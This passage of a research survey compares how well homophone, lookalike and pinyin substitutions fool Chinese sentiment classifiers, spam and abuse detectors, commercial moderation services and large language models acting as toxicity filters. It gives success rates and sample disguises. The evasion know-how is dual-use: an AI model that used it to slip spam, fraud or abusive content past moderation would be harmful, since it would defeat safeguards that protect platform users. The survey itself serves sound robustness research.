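Attacks designed for this setting start from an altered text that the classifier already mislabels, then try to bring its meaning closer to the original. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models* that existing methods usually need many queries and often change the meaning. Their method needs fewer queries, but it replaces words with synonyms, so its results may not apply to homophones.

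An attacker can run the search on their own classifier and submit only the finished text to the platform. The number of queries then hardly matters, but the attack works only if the platform's classifier makes the same mistake.

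## How often do the attacks succeed against sentiment and news classifiers?

Published success rates against sentiment and news classifiers range from 17% to almost 100%. The highest come from attacks that combine homophones with lookalikes, synonyms or other changes. Attacks that use only homophones have changed the label of 34% to 74% of shopping reviews and 17% to 86% of news texts. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up their tests, especially how much of each text they let the attack change.

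### The first attacks, 2019 and 2020

WordHandling (2019) replaces important words with homophones, while CWordAttacker (2020) rewrites them in traditional characters or pinyin. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024) summarizes both attacks before presenting a new one on Tibetan. WordHandling is more useful for judging the effect of sound, because CWordAttacker's switch to traditional characters doesn't involve sound.

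In *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested both programs and their own attack, PGAS, on 11 sentiment classifiers, none of them built on BERT. PGAS replaces only characters that have several readings. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the 11 classifiers, in percentage points, with the smallest and largest falls in brackets.

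| Texts | WordHandling | CWordAttacker | PGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 6.3 (4.2–8.7) | 5.5 (3.1–8.9) | 21.0 (18.0–26.8) |
| Weibo posts | 8.9 (5.9–16.9) | 9.6 (4.1–14.2) | 20.8 (11.6–28.7) |
| Product reviews | 10.3 (7.6–13.8) | 8.7 (4.6–11.7) | 21.0 (16.6–25.4) |

An attack's success rate can be estimated roughly from the fall in accuracy it causes. WordHandling's largest effect was on a classifier of Weibo posts, whose accuracy fell from 89.1% to 72.1%. If the attack didn't correct any of the classifier's mistakes, it succeeded on 19% of the texts the classifier had originally got right. The same calculation gives 35% for PGAS at its best.

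PGAS did much better than WordHandling, which is surprising because relatively few characters have several readings, and WordHandling can also use homophones for characters with only one reading. The settings may have favoured PGAS. Some of its replacements may also match the wrong reading of a character.

### Argot

Liu and colleagues tested Argot on 31,659 reviews of hotels, books and electronic goods. They first attacked two kinds of neural network that were common before BERT, convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect short patterns in a text, and LSTMs, which process it in order. They later added BERT, its retrained version RoBERTa, and ChineseBERT, which also uses the sound and shape of characters. The table gives the black-box results.

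| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based CNN | 89% | 93.73% | 14% |
| Word-based CNN | 90% | 98.31% | 9% |
| Character-based LSTM | 90% | 99.73% | 13% |
| Word-based LSTM | 90% | 99.05% | 9% |
| BERT | 94.71% | 81.47% | 37% |
| RoBERTa | 94.73% | 78.10% | 39% |
| ChineseBERT | 94.87% | 76.99% | 39% |

The high success rates against the four older classifiers come from attacks that combined all five of Argot's kinds of change, with sound used most often. When Argot was limited to one kind, changes based on sound or shape worked best against every classifier. Against the character-based CNN, sound changes alone succeeded 70.1% of the time on average, and shape changes alone 80.1%. These single-method attacks also had to alter more of each text than the combined attack did.

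Even the sound and shape categories overlap. In one review, Argot replaced 很 (hěn, very) in 很不错 ("very good") with 狠 (hěn, ruthless), and the predicted label changed from positive to negative. The paper lists this as a change of shape, but the two characters also sound the same.

Argot succeeded somewhat less often against the BERT-based classifiers, and it had to change roughly three times as many characters to fool them. The extra changes matter as much as the lower success rate, because a review with more than a third of its characters altered is harder to read and looks suspicious.

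Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, using Argot to make CNNs that sorted news into five topics choose a particular wrong one. These attacks succeeded 98.73% of the time on average and changed 12.25% of the characters. Some pairs of topics were much harder than others. Argot made the character-based CNN label education news as sport 84% of the time, and had to change 37% of the characters to do so. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in meaning between the two topics. The news texts were about 1,000 characters long, compared with 80 for the reviews. Argot generally did better on longer texts, probably because they offer more places to make a change.

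### Homophones compared with other substitutions

*Expanding Scope* is the best source for comparing homophones with other substitutions, because it tests each kind separately with the same search. It attacks BERT on 500 shopping reviews and RoBERTa on 500 news texts, skipping any text the classifier already got wrong. The paper calls the news task "entailment", which usually means judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the labels are news topics.

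The synonyms came from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their units of meaning. Another version used a language model to predict words that would fit the gap. The composite attack tried all four kinds of substitution on each word. The researchers ran every attack with and without the language-model filter for changes in meaning.

The first table gives the results for reviews. The share of text changed and the human ratings (on scales of 1 to 5) are for the filtered attacks.

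| Substitution | Success without filter | Success with filter | Text changed | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 74.1% | 49.6% | 38.2% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Lookalikes | 43.2% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| HowNet synonyms | 81.2% | 56.5% | 28.0% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Language-model words | 53.7% | 48.0% | 28.7% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Composite | 96.0% | 87.5% | 31.7% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

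The second table gives the filtered results for news.

| Substitution | Success | Text changed | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 86.2% | 49.6% | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Lookalikes | 59.8% | 46.6% | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| HowNet synonyms | 75.0% | 36.6% | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Language-model words | 75.8% | 40.9% | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Composite | 98.0% | 38.7% | 2.97 | 3.43 |

Homophones were the most successful single substitution on news and came second to synonyms on reviews. The synonyms' lead on reviews is doubtful, because volunteers often thought the original label no longer fitted the text altered with synonyms. *Expanding Scope* explains that the classifiers coped well with common synonyms, so successful attacks tended to use distant ones that didn't fit the context. Homophones might well come first on both tasks if the comparison counted only texts that kept their meaning.

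Homophone substitutions changed the largest share of the text in both tables, so a strict limit on changes would probably lower their success rate more than that of the other methods.

Lookalikes did worse than homophones here, but better in Argot's test on the character-based CNN. Argot uses a neural network to find the character that looks most like the original, while *Expanding Scope* picks at random from characters that share a component with it. The tests also used different classifiers, so the results don't show which kind of change is generally stronger.

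On the reviews, the filter reduced the success rate of homophone substitution by a third, but some of the texts it rejected may have been readable. On news, the success rate was the same with and without the filter, even though the attack altered half the text. The filter evidently rejected very little there, so passing it is weak evidence that a news text kept its meaning.

### ISSC and a common test

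Wang and colleagues tested ISSC, their immune-algorithm attack, on six classifiers and five datasets. They also ran Argot and *Expanding Scope* on the same texts, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate papers. Across all the tests, ISSC succeeded 97.3% of the time and changed 12.3% of the characters. *Expanding Scope* succeeded 95.0% of the time and changed 17.9% of the characters, while Argot succeeded 94.7% of the time and changed 14.9%.

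The table shows the results against BERT, with the success rate first and the share of characters changed second.

| Texts | Average length in characters | Argot | *Expanding Scope* | ISSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinanews (news) | 116 | 89.4% / 18.7% | 90.7% / 18.8% | 93.5% / 13.9% |
| ChnSentiCorp (reviews) | 108 | 90.4% / 19.4% | 92.5% / 22.1% | 96.2% / 13.4% |
| Ctrip (hotel reviews) | 139 | 96.8% / 9.6% | 97.0% / 9.9% | 97.0% / 7.0% |
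| JD.com (shopping reviews) | 43 | 96.2% / 27.1% | 92.7% / 37.4% | 97.1% / 26.7% |
| OCNLI (inference) | 24 | 96.0% / 7.0% | 97.4% / 9.1% | 98.0% / 8.1% |

Every attack succeeds more than 89% of the time, so the success rates barely distinguish the methods. ISSC's clearest advantage is that it usually changes fewer characters, but it needs thousands of queries per text. Its results don't measure the effect of sound alone, because it chooses replacements by both sound and shape.

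The perturbation rate depends heavily on text length. ISSC altered 7% of the average Ctrip review and almost 27% of the average JD.com review, which is about ten or eleven characters in both cases. Short reviews therefore aren't necessarily harder to attack, even though a larger share of their text changes.

OCNLI is a different task, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. ISSC changed the classifier's answer by altering about two characters in the first sentence.

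These results assume that the attacker can query the classifier. Wang and colleagues also built altered reviews against DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and gave them to five classifiers that ISSC had never queried. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 80.0%, which suggests that the reviews fooled it about one time in six, whereas the direct attack on BERT had succeeded 96% of the time on the same collection. The other four classifiers lost between 11 and 21 percentage points. An attacker who can't query the target classifier is therefore much less likely to succeed.

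Targeted attacks were also harder. ISSC made BERT assign a chosen news topic about 80% of the time, while Argot succeeded 63% of the time for one topic and 75% for another. Argot's own paper reported 98.73%, but that was against CNNs and on much longer texts.

### Newer tests from 2025

Xia and Zhang tested their beam-search attack on a CNN, a recurrent network and BERT, on two tasks. Accuracy fell by at least 63.84 percentage points. Since no classifier starts above 100% accuracy, the attack must have fooled each one on at least that percentage of the texts it had originally classified correctly. The attack uses the shape and other features of characters as well as their sound, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of homophones alone.

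The other test from that year does isolate them. *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called CMAttack and compares it with earlier programs. CMAttack chooses among substitutions based on sound, shape or meaning. It can replace a character with a homophone and add the syllable's final in Latin letters, so that 系统 (xìtǒng, system) becomes 系通ong. The extra letters may help a reader notice that the character stands for a sound.

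The table gives the success rate against BERT, followed by the perturbation rate.

| Attack | Shopping reviews | Hotel reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones only | 34.1% / 17.5% | 41.0% / 16.1% | 17.4% / 19.8% |
| Homophones with added finals | 35.3% / 14.5% | 41.8% / 11.3% | 18.7% / 17.6% |
| CWordAttacker | 32.7% / 17.4% | 36.2% / 15.4% | 27.2% / 19.0% |
| Composite attack from *Expanding Scope* | 59.1% / 17.5% | 62.3% / 15.2% | 39.4% / 18.8% |
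| CMAttack | 63.7% / 16.6% | 65.8% / 15.0% | 44.2% / 17.9% |

Homophone substitution alone was roughly half as effective as CMAttack on shopping reviews, and less than half as effective on news. It altered less than a fifth of the text in this test, which fits the results in *Expanding Scope*, where homophone substitution had to alter a lot of text to succeed.

CMAttack's success rates against RoBERTa were only 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points lower. Both target models were several years old in 2025, so these results don't show how well the attacks work on current large language models.

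### Why the rates can't be ranked across papers

The success rate of the composite attack from *Expanding Scope* differed widely between two tests on shopping reviews. The attack fooled BERT on 87.5% of reviews in the original paper, but on only 59.1% in a 2025 comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues. It changed 31.7% of the text in the first test and 17.5% in the second. Nearly all the perturbation rates in the 2025 comparison lie between 11% and 20%, which suggests that the researchers capped the number of changes.

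The results against RoBERTa on news differ even more:

| Who ran *Expanding Scope*'s attack | News texts | Success | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expanding Scope* | Chinanews | 98.0% | 38.7% |
| Wang and colleagues (ISSC) | Chinanews | 98.7% | 18.8% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues (CMAttack) | THUNews, about nine words each | 37.5% | 19.3% |

The first two tests used the same news collection and had nearly identical success rates, but the reported share of text changed differs by a factor of two. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues count characters, while *Expanding Scope* works with whole words and probably counts those. Replacing one character of a two-character word changes the whole word but only half of its characters. The third test used much shorter texts, which gave the attack fewer words to change.

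Papers also differ on which texts they count. *Expanding Scope* leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The figures for CMAttack imply the same rule: BERT's accuracy on the shopping reviews fell from 93.7% to 34.0%, a drop equal to 63.7% of its original accuracy. Liu and colleagues define Argot's success rate less precisely, as the share of test sentences that the program altered successfully. They can't have counted existing mistakes as failures, because a classifier with 90% accuracy would then limit the success rate to 90%, and the rate for the character-based CNN was 93.73%. If they counted existing mistakes as successes, leaving them out would lower that rate to 93.0%.

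The difference between the success rate and the drop in accuracy is small there because the classifier made few mistakes to begin with, but it can be much larger. Cao and colleagues report that their attack on a Tibetan sentiment classifier had a success rate of 63.8%, yet accuracy fell by only 22.4 percentage points. They count any change of label as a success, and with only two labels, changing a wrong label makes it right. If their rate covers all the test texts, the attack changed the label from right to wrong on 43.1% of them and from wrong to right on 20.7%.

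Attacks also differ in how many queries they make, which makes their success rates harder to compare. An attack that makes thousands of queries per text should find more successful changes than one that makes a hundred or two, even if both use the same homophones. A fair ranking would test every attack on the same texts and classifier, with the same limits on queries and changes. The tests by Wang and colleagues and by Wang, Liu and colleagues come closest, but each team was comparing its own attack with rivals.

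### Is a changed label always the classifier's mistake?

An attack counts as successful when the label changes, but sometimes the new label is reasonable. One language-model substitution in *Expanding Scope* altered a hotel review that complained, among other things, that there was no Wi-Fi. It replaced 没有 (there is no) with 使用 (use), which removed that complaint, and the label changed from negative to positive. The classifier may simply have been responding to a less critical review.

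Other reviews had no clear label. One customer wrote that some fruit looked all right but wasn't as red as an apple, and that they hadn't tasted it yet. The classifier labeled this review positive with only 54% confidence. After a lookalike replaced one character, it labeled the review negative with 72% confidence. A person could reasonably choose either label, so we learn little about the classifier from this success.

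Homophones raise the problem less often because a reader who recognizes the sound recovers the original meaning, but they can still create misleading words. One of CMAttack's examples is a computer review that ends with 进不去 (jìn bú qù, "can't get in"). The program changed this to 进步u去, and the label changed from negative to positive. The character 步 (bù, step) stands for 不 (not), but 进步 (jìnbù) also means "progress". Readers could still find the original complaint, but they might miss it if they read quickly.

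To find out how often people are misled, Wang, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify altered texts as well.

| Texts altered by CMAttack | BERT's accuracy: original → altered | People's accuracy: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | 93.7% → 34.0% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 94.5% → 32.3% | 97.0% → 94.6% |
| News | 93.4% → 52.2% | 95.0% → 92.8% |

People's accuracy hardly changed, so most of the changed labels seem to be the classifier's mistakes. CMAttack fooled BERT on about 60% of the shopping reviews, while people misclassified 6%. Even if every review that people got wrong had also fooled BERT, people would still have correctly labeled about nine in ten of the reviews that fooled it, assuming the reviews they saw were typical of the whole set.

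As in the Argot survey, correct labels don't show that people decoded every altered word. Correct labels are still a fair standard for sentiment, because a classifier should be able to judge a review from the rest of its text if a person can.

The standard works less well for inference, where one word can determine the answer. "He bought a car" implies that he acquired one. If an attack replaces 买 (mǎi, buy) with 卖 (mài, sell), the implication no longer holds, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The high success rates on OCNLI may include cases like this.

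## How often do they get past spam, abuse and pornography detectors?

In a 2020 study, two ordinary classifiers caught only 33% to 50% of the abusive and pornographic posts that real users had disguised. Automated attacks in the same study evaded those classifiers 84% to 89% of the time, and four commercial services 81% to 94% of the time. These rates combine six kinds of change, and the systems are now old. When a 2023 test tried homophones separately on two Chinese services, 27% to 77% of the texts the services had originally caught got through.

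Detecting spam and abuse differs from judging reviews because the writer wants to avoid detection. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes spam campaigns that disguise messages leading people to websites for pornography, fraud, gambling or illegal trade. Spammers can disguise these messages only so far, because readers need the exact web address, whereas they need only the gist of an insult.

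People also mix methods more freely than most programs do. Li and colleagues found an advertisement on the messaging service WeChat that wrote 加我微信 (jiā wǒ wēixìn, "add me on WeChat") as 茄莪薇芯. The first three substitutes are the original characters with a plant symbol on top, and the third, 薇 (wēi), also keeps the original sound. The fourth, 芯 (xīn), keeps only the sound, with a different tone. A program that looked for homophones would probably miss 莪 (é), which doesn't sound like 我 (wǒ).

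An attack's success rate applies to one detector at one point in time, because the detector's owner can respond by listing new spellings, stripping out symbols or retraining the classifier.

### Spam

*Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 97,780 text messages and 74,598 product reviews, slightly under half of them spam. The spam messages were mostly scams and false advertising, and the spam reviews were mostly abuse. One message replaced the 微 in 微信 (WeChat) with its homophone 薇, and replaced 红包 (hóngbāo, a gift of money) with 江包 (jiāngbāo, "river packet"), which looks similar but sounds different.

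The researchers trained classifiers on half of the texts, all in their original spelling, and tested them on disguised ones. This imitates a spammer who invents spellings that are not in the training data. A convolutional network with ordinary character vectors correctly labelled 80.7% of the test messages and 69.3% of the test reviews.

Those accuracies don't show how much spam got through. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of spam a classifier catches with the share of its spam alarms that are correct. If the scores refer to the spam class, they imply that the network caught about 64% of spam messages and 42% of spam reviews. It wrongly flagged only 4% of normal messages and 7% of normal reviews, so most of its mistakes were missed spam. A model that also used information about which characters sound or look alike caught about 76% of spam messages and 73% of spam reviews.

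However, these results don't show how much the disguises reduce accuracy, because Jiang and colleagues report no test on the same spam in its original spelling, and some of the test spam had no disguise. They also don't report what share of the disguises used sound. Their average of 297 variants per character is the number of links in their table of similar characters divided by the number of characters. About 20% of the links, or 58 per character, are based on pronunciation. The table lists possible substitutes, so these counts don't show which ones spammers used.

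*Chinese Spam Detection Using a Hybrid BiGRU-CNN Network* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of homophones alone. The researchers tested classifiers on 69,415 chat-room messages, half of them spam, and replaced up to 30% of the characters with random homophones. Across six ordinary classifiers, average accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.3%, and the share of spam caught fell from 89.4% to 84.4%. A model that also used pinyin lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

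That is a small loss for so many changes, probably because the program chose characters at random. A spammer would change words like 微信 (WeChat) and leave words like "hello" alone. The training messages also came from real chat rooms, where spammers were already disguising words, so the classifiers may have learned some common substitutes. The test therefore measures resistance to careless misspelling better than it measures resistance to a determined spammer.

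In *GCC-Spam*, Wang, Xu and Pan (2025) present another detector, which caught 98% of the spam in a collection that included disguised texts. The version they compared it with caught 97%, but that version also used the sound and shape of characters, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary classifier would miss. The paper also doesn't report separate results for the disguised texts, and if most of the spam was in plain spelling, a detector could miss many disguised messages and still score well.

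The most recent evidence comes from the telecoms operator China Unicom. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real text messages, divided about equally between fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless messages. Most of the harmful messages contained disguises. One detector, a language model with nine billion parameters, was trained on 30,000 labelled messages that included disguised ones, but it still classified 21% of the harmful messages as harmless.

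A far larger model missed only 6%, but Huang and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive to run on every message. Their training method reduced the smaller model's misses to about 10%. The disguises tested include homophones, such as 稳砖 (wěnzhuān, "steady brick") for 稳赚 (wěnzhuàn, "guaranteed profit"), and abbreviations, such as VX for WeChat. The paper doesn't report how often each kind got through.

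### Posts that real users disguised

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on abuse and pornography in their 2020 paper on TextShield. They collected 40,000 comments for each of the two tasks from Weibo, the shopping site Taobao and other platforms. Alibaba's moderation service labelled the comments, and native speakers then checked the labels. The resulting dataset for each task contained 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal comments, which had no disguised words and averaged about 40 characters.

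The researchers also gathered 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts in which users had disguised at least one word. They tested two classifiers without any defence: a convolutional network (CNN) and a bidirectional LSTM.

| Classifier and task | Accuracy on ordinary test posts | Disguised posts caught: one change | Disguised posts caught: more than three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, abuse | 88% | 48.8% | 45.8% |
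| LSTM, abuse | 86% | 35.0% | 32.8% |
| CNN, pornography | 90% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| LSTM, pornography | 87% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

Disguising more than one word made little difference. Posts with a single disguised word already got past the classifiers more than half the time, perhaps because users disguised the word that mattered most.

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because half of the ordinary posts were normal, whereas all the disguised posts were toxic. Accuracy on the disguised posts is therefore the same as the detection rate. A classifier with 88% accuracy on the ordinary posts could have caught as few as 76% of the toxic ones, if all its mistakes were missed toxic posts. Its detection rate on the disguised posts was still 27 percentage points lower than that.

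Some of that gap may have other causes. People who disguise their posts may also write more indirectly or discuss different subjects. Li and colleagues restored the original spelling of every disguised post by hand, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they don't report how many restored posts the undefended classifiers caught.

Real posts were disguised more heavily than the artificial examples that the researchers generated for training. Restoring a post to normal Chinese took edits amounting to 29% of its length for abuse and 34% for pornography, compared with about 20% for the artificial examples.

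### Automated attacks on classifiers and commercial services

Li and colleagues adapted TextBugger, a program built for English, to attack the same Chinese classifiers automatically. Like the attacks described earlier, it starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output. It could change at most four words, using any of the six kinds of change, and had to keep the text similar in meaning, as measured by another model.

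The researchers also attacked moderation services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease. All four companies said their services could handle substitutions based on sound and shape.

| Target | Abuse: accuracy before attack | Abuse: success rate | Abuse: words changed | Pornography: accuracy before attack | Pornography: success rate | Pornography: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | 86.0% | 2.19 | 90% | 83.9% | 2.12 |
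| LSTM | 86% | 89.1% | 1.87 | 87% | 84.6% | 2.11 |
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 1.34 | 86.9% | 88.4% | 1.71 |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 1.36 | 89.2% | 89.7% | 1.88 |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 1.34 | 71.0% | 81.4% | 1.67 |
| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 1.38 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 1.90 |

The commercial services were about as easy to fool as the undefended classifiers, and the attack had to change fewer words. Higher accuracy on ordinary posts didn't protect them. Baidu's service was the most accurate of the four on pornography, yet the attack succeeded against it most often.

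Changing fewer than two words can still take many character edits. Writing 生日 (shēngrì, birthday) as sheng ri, for example, replaces two characters with seven letters and a space. In the successful attacks on the CNN and LSTM, the altered text differed from the original by eight or nine character edits on average, about a fifth of the length of a typical post.

The test's rates are hard to apply to real platforms, partly because the attack queried the commercial services an average of 33 to 51 times per text, which gave it far more feedback than an ordinary user gets.

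Also, some of the successful attacks may not have been evasions. Li and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified texts for each classifier, drawn from held-out data that contained only about 2,000 toxic posts per task. The classifiers probably missed some of those toxic posts, so the sample would have included normal posts unless it was smaller than the paper states. Getting a classifier to label a normal post toxic doesn't help anyone get past a filter.

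These results also reflect the services as they were in 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Alibaba and were preparing to add their defence to its service, so at least one of the four services was about to change.

### A newer test of commercial services

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Baidu's and Huawei's services again, but with one kind of change at a time. For each collection of texts, its program listed the 20 words most typical of toxic content. It then changed every listed word that appeared in a text and submitted the result once, without searching for the best substitution.

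The researchers started with texts that each service had caught in their original spelling. The last four columns of the table show the attack success rate, which is the share of those texts that got through after each kind of change.

| Texts and service | Caught in original spelling | Homophones | Pinyin initials | Inserted symbols | Inserted ordinary characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, Baidu | 65% | 26.8% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 12.1% |
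| Abuse, Huawei | 39% | 77.4% | 63.4% | 2.2% | 56.2% |
| Spam, Baidu | 28% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| Spam, Huawei | 29% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 1.8% | 63.5% |
| Pornography, Baidu | 59% | 36.6% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Pornography, Huawei | 55% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 0.4% | 49.3% |

Homophones worked on every kind of text, even without a search. They were much more effective against Huawei's service than Baidu's, especially on abusive text. Combining single-character and whole-word changes raised the success rate by at most nine percentage points over homophones alone.

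Baidu's and Huawei's detectors both missed more than 70% of the spam before anyone altered it. If each original produced one altered text, homophones reduced the share of all spam caught from 28% to about 14% at Baidu and from 29% to about 7% at Huawei. For abuse, the detection rate fell from 65% to 48% at Baidu and from 39% to 9% at Huawei.

The low baseline for spam may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as spam. Wang, Xu and Pan note that one platform may classify a message as spam while another classifies it as normal. The test messages came from Taobao, and a general moderation service may tolerate advertising that a shopping site would remove. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that Baidu's results may stem from the company's reliance on advertising for most of its revenue.

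Baidu's service may have improved after 2020, but these two tests can't show whether it did. The success rate was 93.8% for abuse in the first test and 26.8% for homophones in the second. However, the 2020 attack could choose among six kinds of change and adjust its choices after every query, while the 2023 program had a single attempt. The two tests also used different posts.

Inserting a symbol such as * or # inside a word almost never worked against either service. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to rules that clean up the text before classification, and cite a Baidu patent for removing unusual characters. Inserting an ordinary character worked much better, because a cleaning rule can't delete ordinary characters without damaging normal text.

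### Which changes people use, and which work

In the disguised posts that Li and colleagues collected, the two most common changes were inserting a meaningless character and writing a word in pinyin. Switching to traditional characters was less common. Li and colleagues suggest that people prefer the first two because they are easy to type, and avoid traditional characters because a service can convert them back automatically.

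Wang, Huang and colleagues found a different ranking in 2,000 English and Chinese texts. Only 121 of the 1,476 toxic texts (8%) contained deliberate disguises. Homophones made up 36% of these disguises, abbreviations 16% and inserted characters 13%.

The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. *MTTM* counts "Bu" for 不 (bù, not) as a homophone, while TextShield has a separate category for pinyin. The *MTTM* sample is also small and includes English spellings such as "Nite" for "Night". TextShield's 4,000 posts are better evidence of what Chinese users did, at least around 2020.

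The automated attack chose different disguises from the users. It seldom relied on insertion, which had little effect on the classifiers' confidence, and often chose pinyin with a small alteration, such as a capital letter or a full stop inside a syllable. A program can measure which disguise works best, but someone posting by hand can't see the classifier's confidence, so they are likely to choose a disguise that is quick to write and easy to read.

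Altered pinyin was also among the changes that TextShield's own defence handled worst. Li and colleagues say this is partly because their classifiers read text character by character, and a word in pinyin has several times as many characters as the original. They also say the altered spellings are too varied for a training set to cover more than a few of them.

Length is a problem for the CNN because it looks for patterns two, three or four characters long, so it can match 生日 as a unit but only fragments of sheng ri. All the classifiers also had a maximum length of 50 characters. Converting two such words to pinyin would lengthen a 42-character post to 54, so the end would probably be cut off.

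The number of possible spellings grows just as quickly. Replacing one of the seven letters in sheng ri with any other letter gives 7 × 25 = 175 spellings. Deleting a letter gives seven more, and swapping neighbouring letters within a syllable gives five. Many of these would be hard to read, but even the readable ones are too numerous for a classifier to have been trained on them all.

None of TextShield's success rates can serve as a rate for homophones, because the attack could pick whichever of the six changes worked best on each word. *MTTM* reports homophones and initials separately, but some of the texts with initials may have got through because the toxic word had become unreadable. The program abbreviated every target word, whether or not people use that abbreviation. Two annotators rated a sample of the altered texts as still clearly toxic, at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but that average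 covers all eleven kinds of change and both languages. *MTTM* also has no separate test of full pinyin, so it can't show whether the commercial services can now deal with the altered spellings that TextShield handled poorly.

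## Do large language models recognise the disguised text?

Large language models often miss disguised toxic text. In the largest test, nine models from 2024 and 2025 caught an average of 86% of toxic Chinese sentences in their original spelling, but only 51% after homophones replaced the toxic words and 79% after full pinyin did. GPT-4o's performance fell far less in another test, where the homophones could appear anywhere in the sentence. No toxicity test of models released in 2026 seems to isolate substitution by sound, so these results may not describe current models.

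A large language model is trained on a very large amount of text and follows written instructions, called prompts. To use one as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt that describes offensive content, adds the post and asks for a 1 or a 0. The model's training text probably includes many posts in which 辣鸡 means rubbish, so it may recognize common disguises that are missing from a smaller classifier's training data, but this helps little with a new string such as 蜡寄.

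### Homophones anywhere in the sentence

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 2,293 offensive and 2,289 inoffensive sentences from ToxiCN, a collection of posts from Chinese forums. They favoured inoffensive sentences that contained swear words, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting those. A program then replaced 30% of the characters in every sentence with homophones, and it could change any word in its homophone dictionary. In one example, 河南人 (Hénánrén, people from Henan province) became 贺楠仁.

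The paper reports macro F1. F1, the measure from the spam tests, combines recall, which for the offensive label is the detection rate, with precision, the share of texts given a label that deserve it:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "offensive" and "inoffensive", so it also penalizes false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the scores with Chinese prompts.

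| Classifier | Original text | Homophones | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.069 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.031 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.022 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.023 |
| COLDetector (built on BERT, no prompt) | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.043 |
| List of swear words (no prompt) | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.297 |

GPT-4o's performance fell more than that of the other language models, but it still did better on the altered sentences than they did on the originals. Xiao and colleagues trained the three smaller models on a separate collection of offensive posts, but only prompted GPT-4o.

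The figures for the word list are doubtful. Homophones certainly defeat exact matching, but the score of 0.003 for the disguised text is probably not a macro F1. A list that flagged nothing would still score about 0.33 on this collection, because it would label every inoffensive sentence correctly. The score for the original text is also too low. Xiao and colleagues chose only offensive sentences that contained a listed word, so the same list should catch them all and score at least 0.33.

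GPT-4o's explanations show that homophones don't cause all of its wrong labels. In one sentence, the program had changed only 好 (hǎo, good) to 号 (hào, number). GPT-4o quoted the phrase with 好 restored, but mistook an insulting nickname, which the program hadn't changed, for a chocolate egg with a toy inside. In another sentence, it read 家爆 as 家暴 (jiābào, domestic violence), which sounds the same but wasn't the intended word. It still correctly labelled that sentence offensive.

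### Homophones in the words that matter

Yang and colleagues also used ToxiCN to build CNTP, but they altered the toxic words themselves. GPT-4o-mini picked out those words in 2,533 sentences, and human annotators judged 98.6% of its choices correct. The table shows the detection rates with a Chinese prompt.

| Model | Original text | Homophones | Pinyin initials | Full pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
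| o3-mini | 91.8% | 48.6% | 57.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 49.0% | 55.7% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5% | 44.2% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.5% | 45.9% | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 39.0% | 41.7% | 74.5% |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 72.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6% | 60.7% | 69.2% | 82.1% |
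| Average | 86.2% | 51.3% | 56.5% | 79.4% |

Yang and colleagues write that detection was consistently below 60% for homophones and initials. This is true of seven of the nine models here, but Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B exceeded 60% on both.

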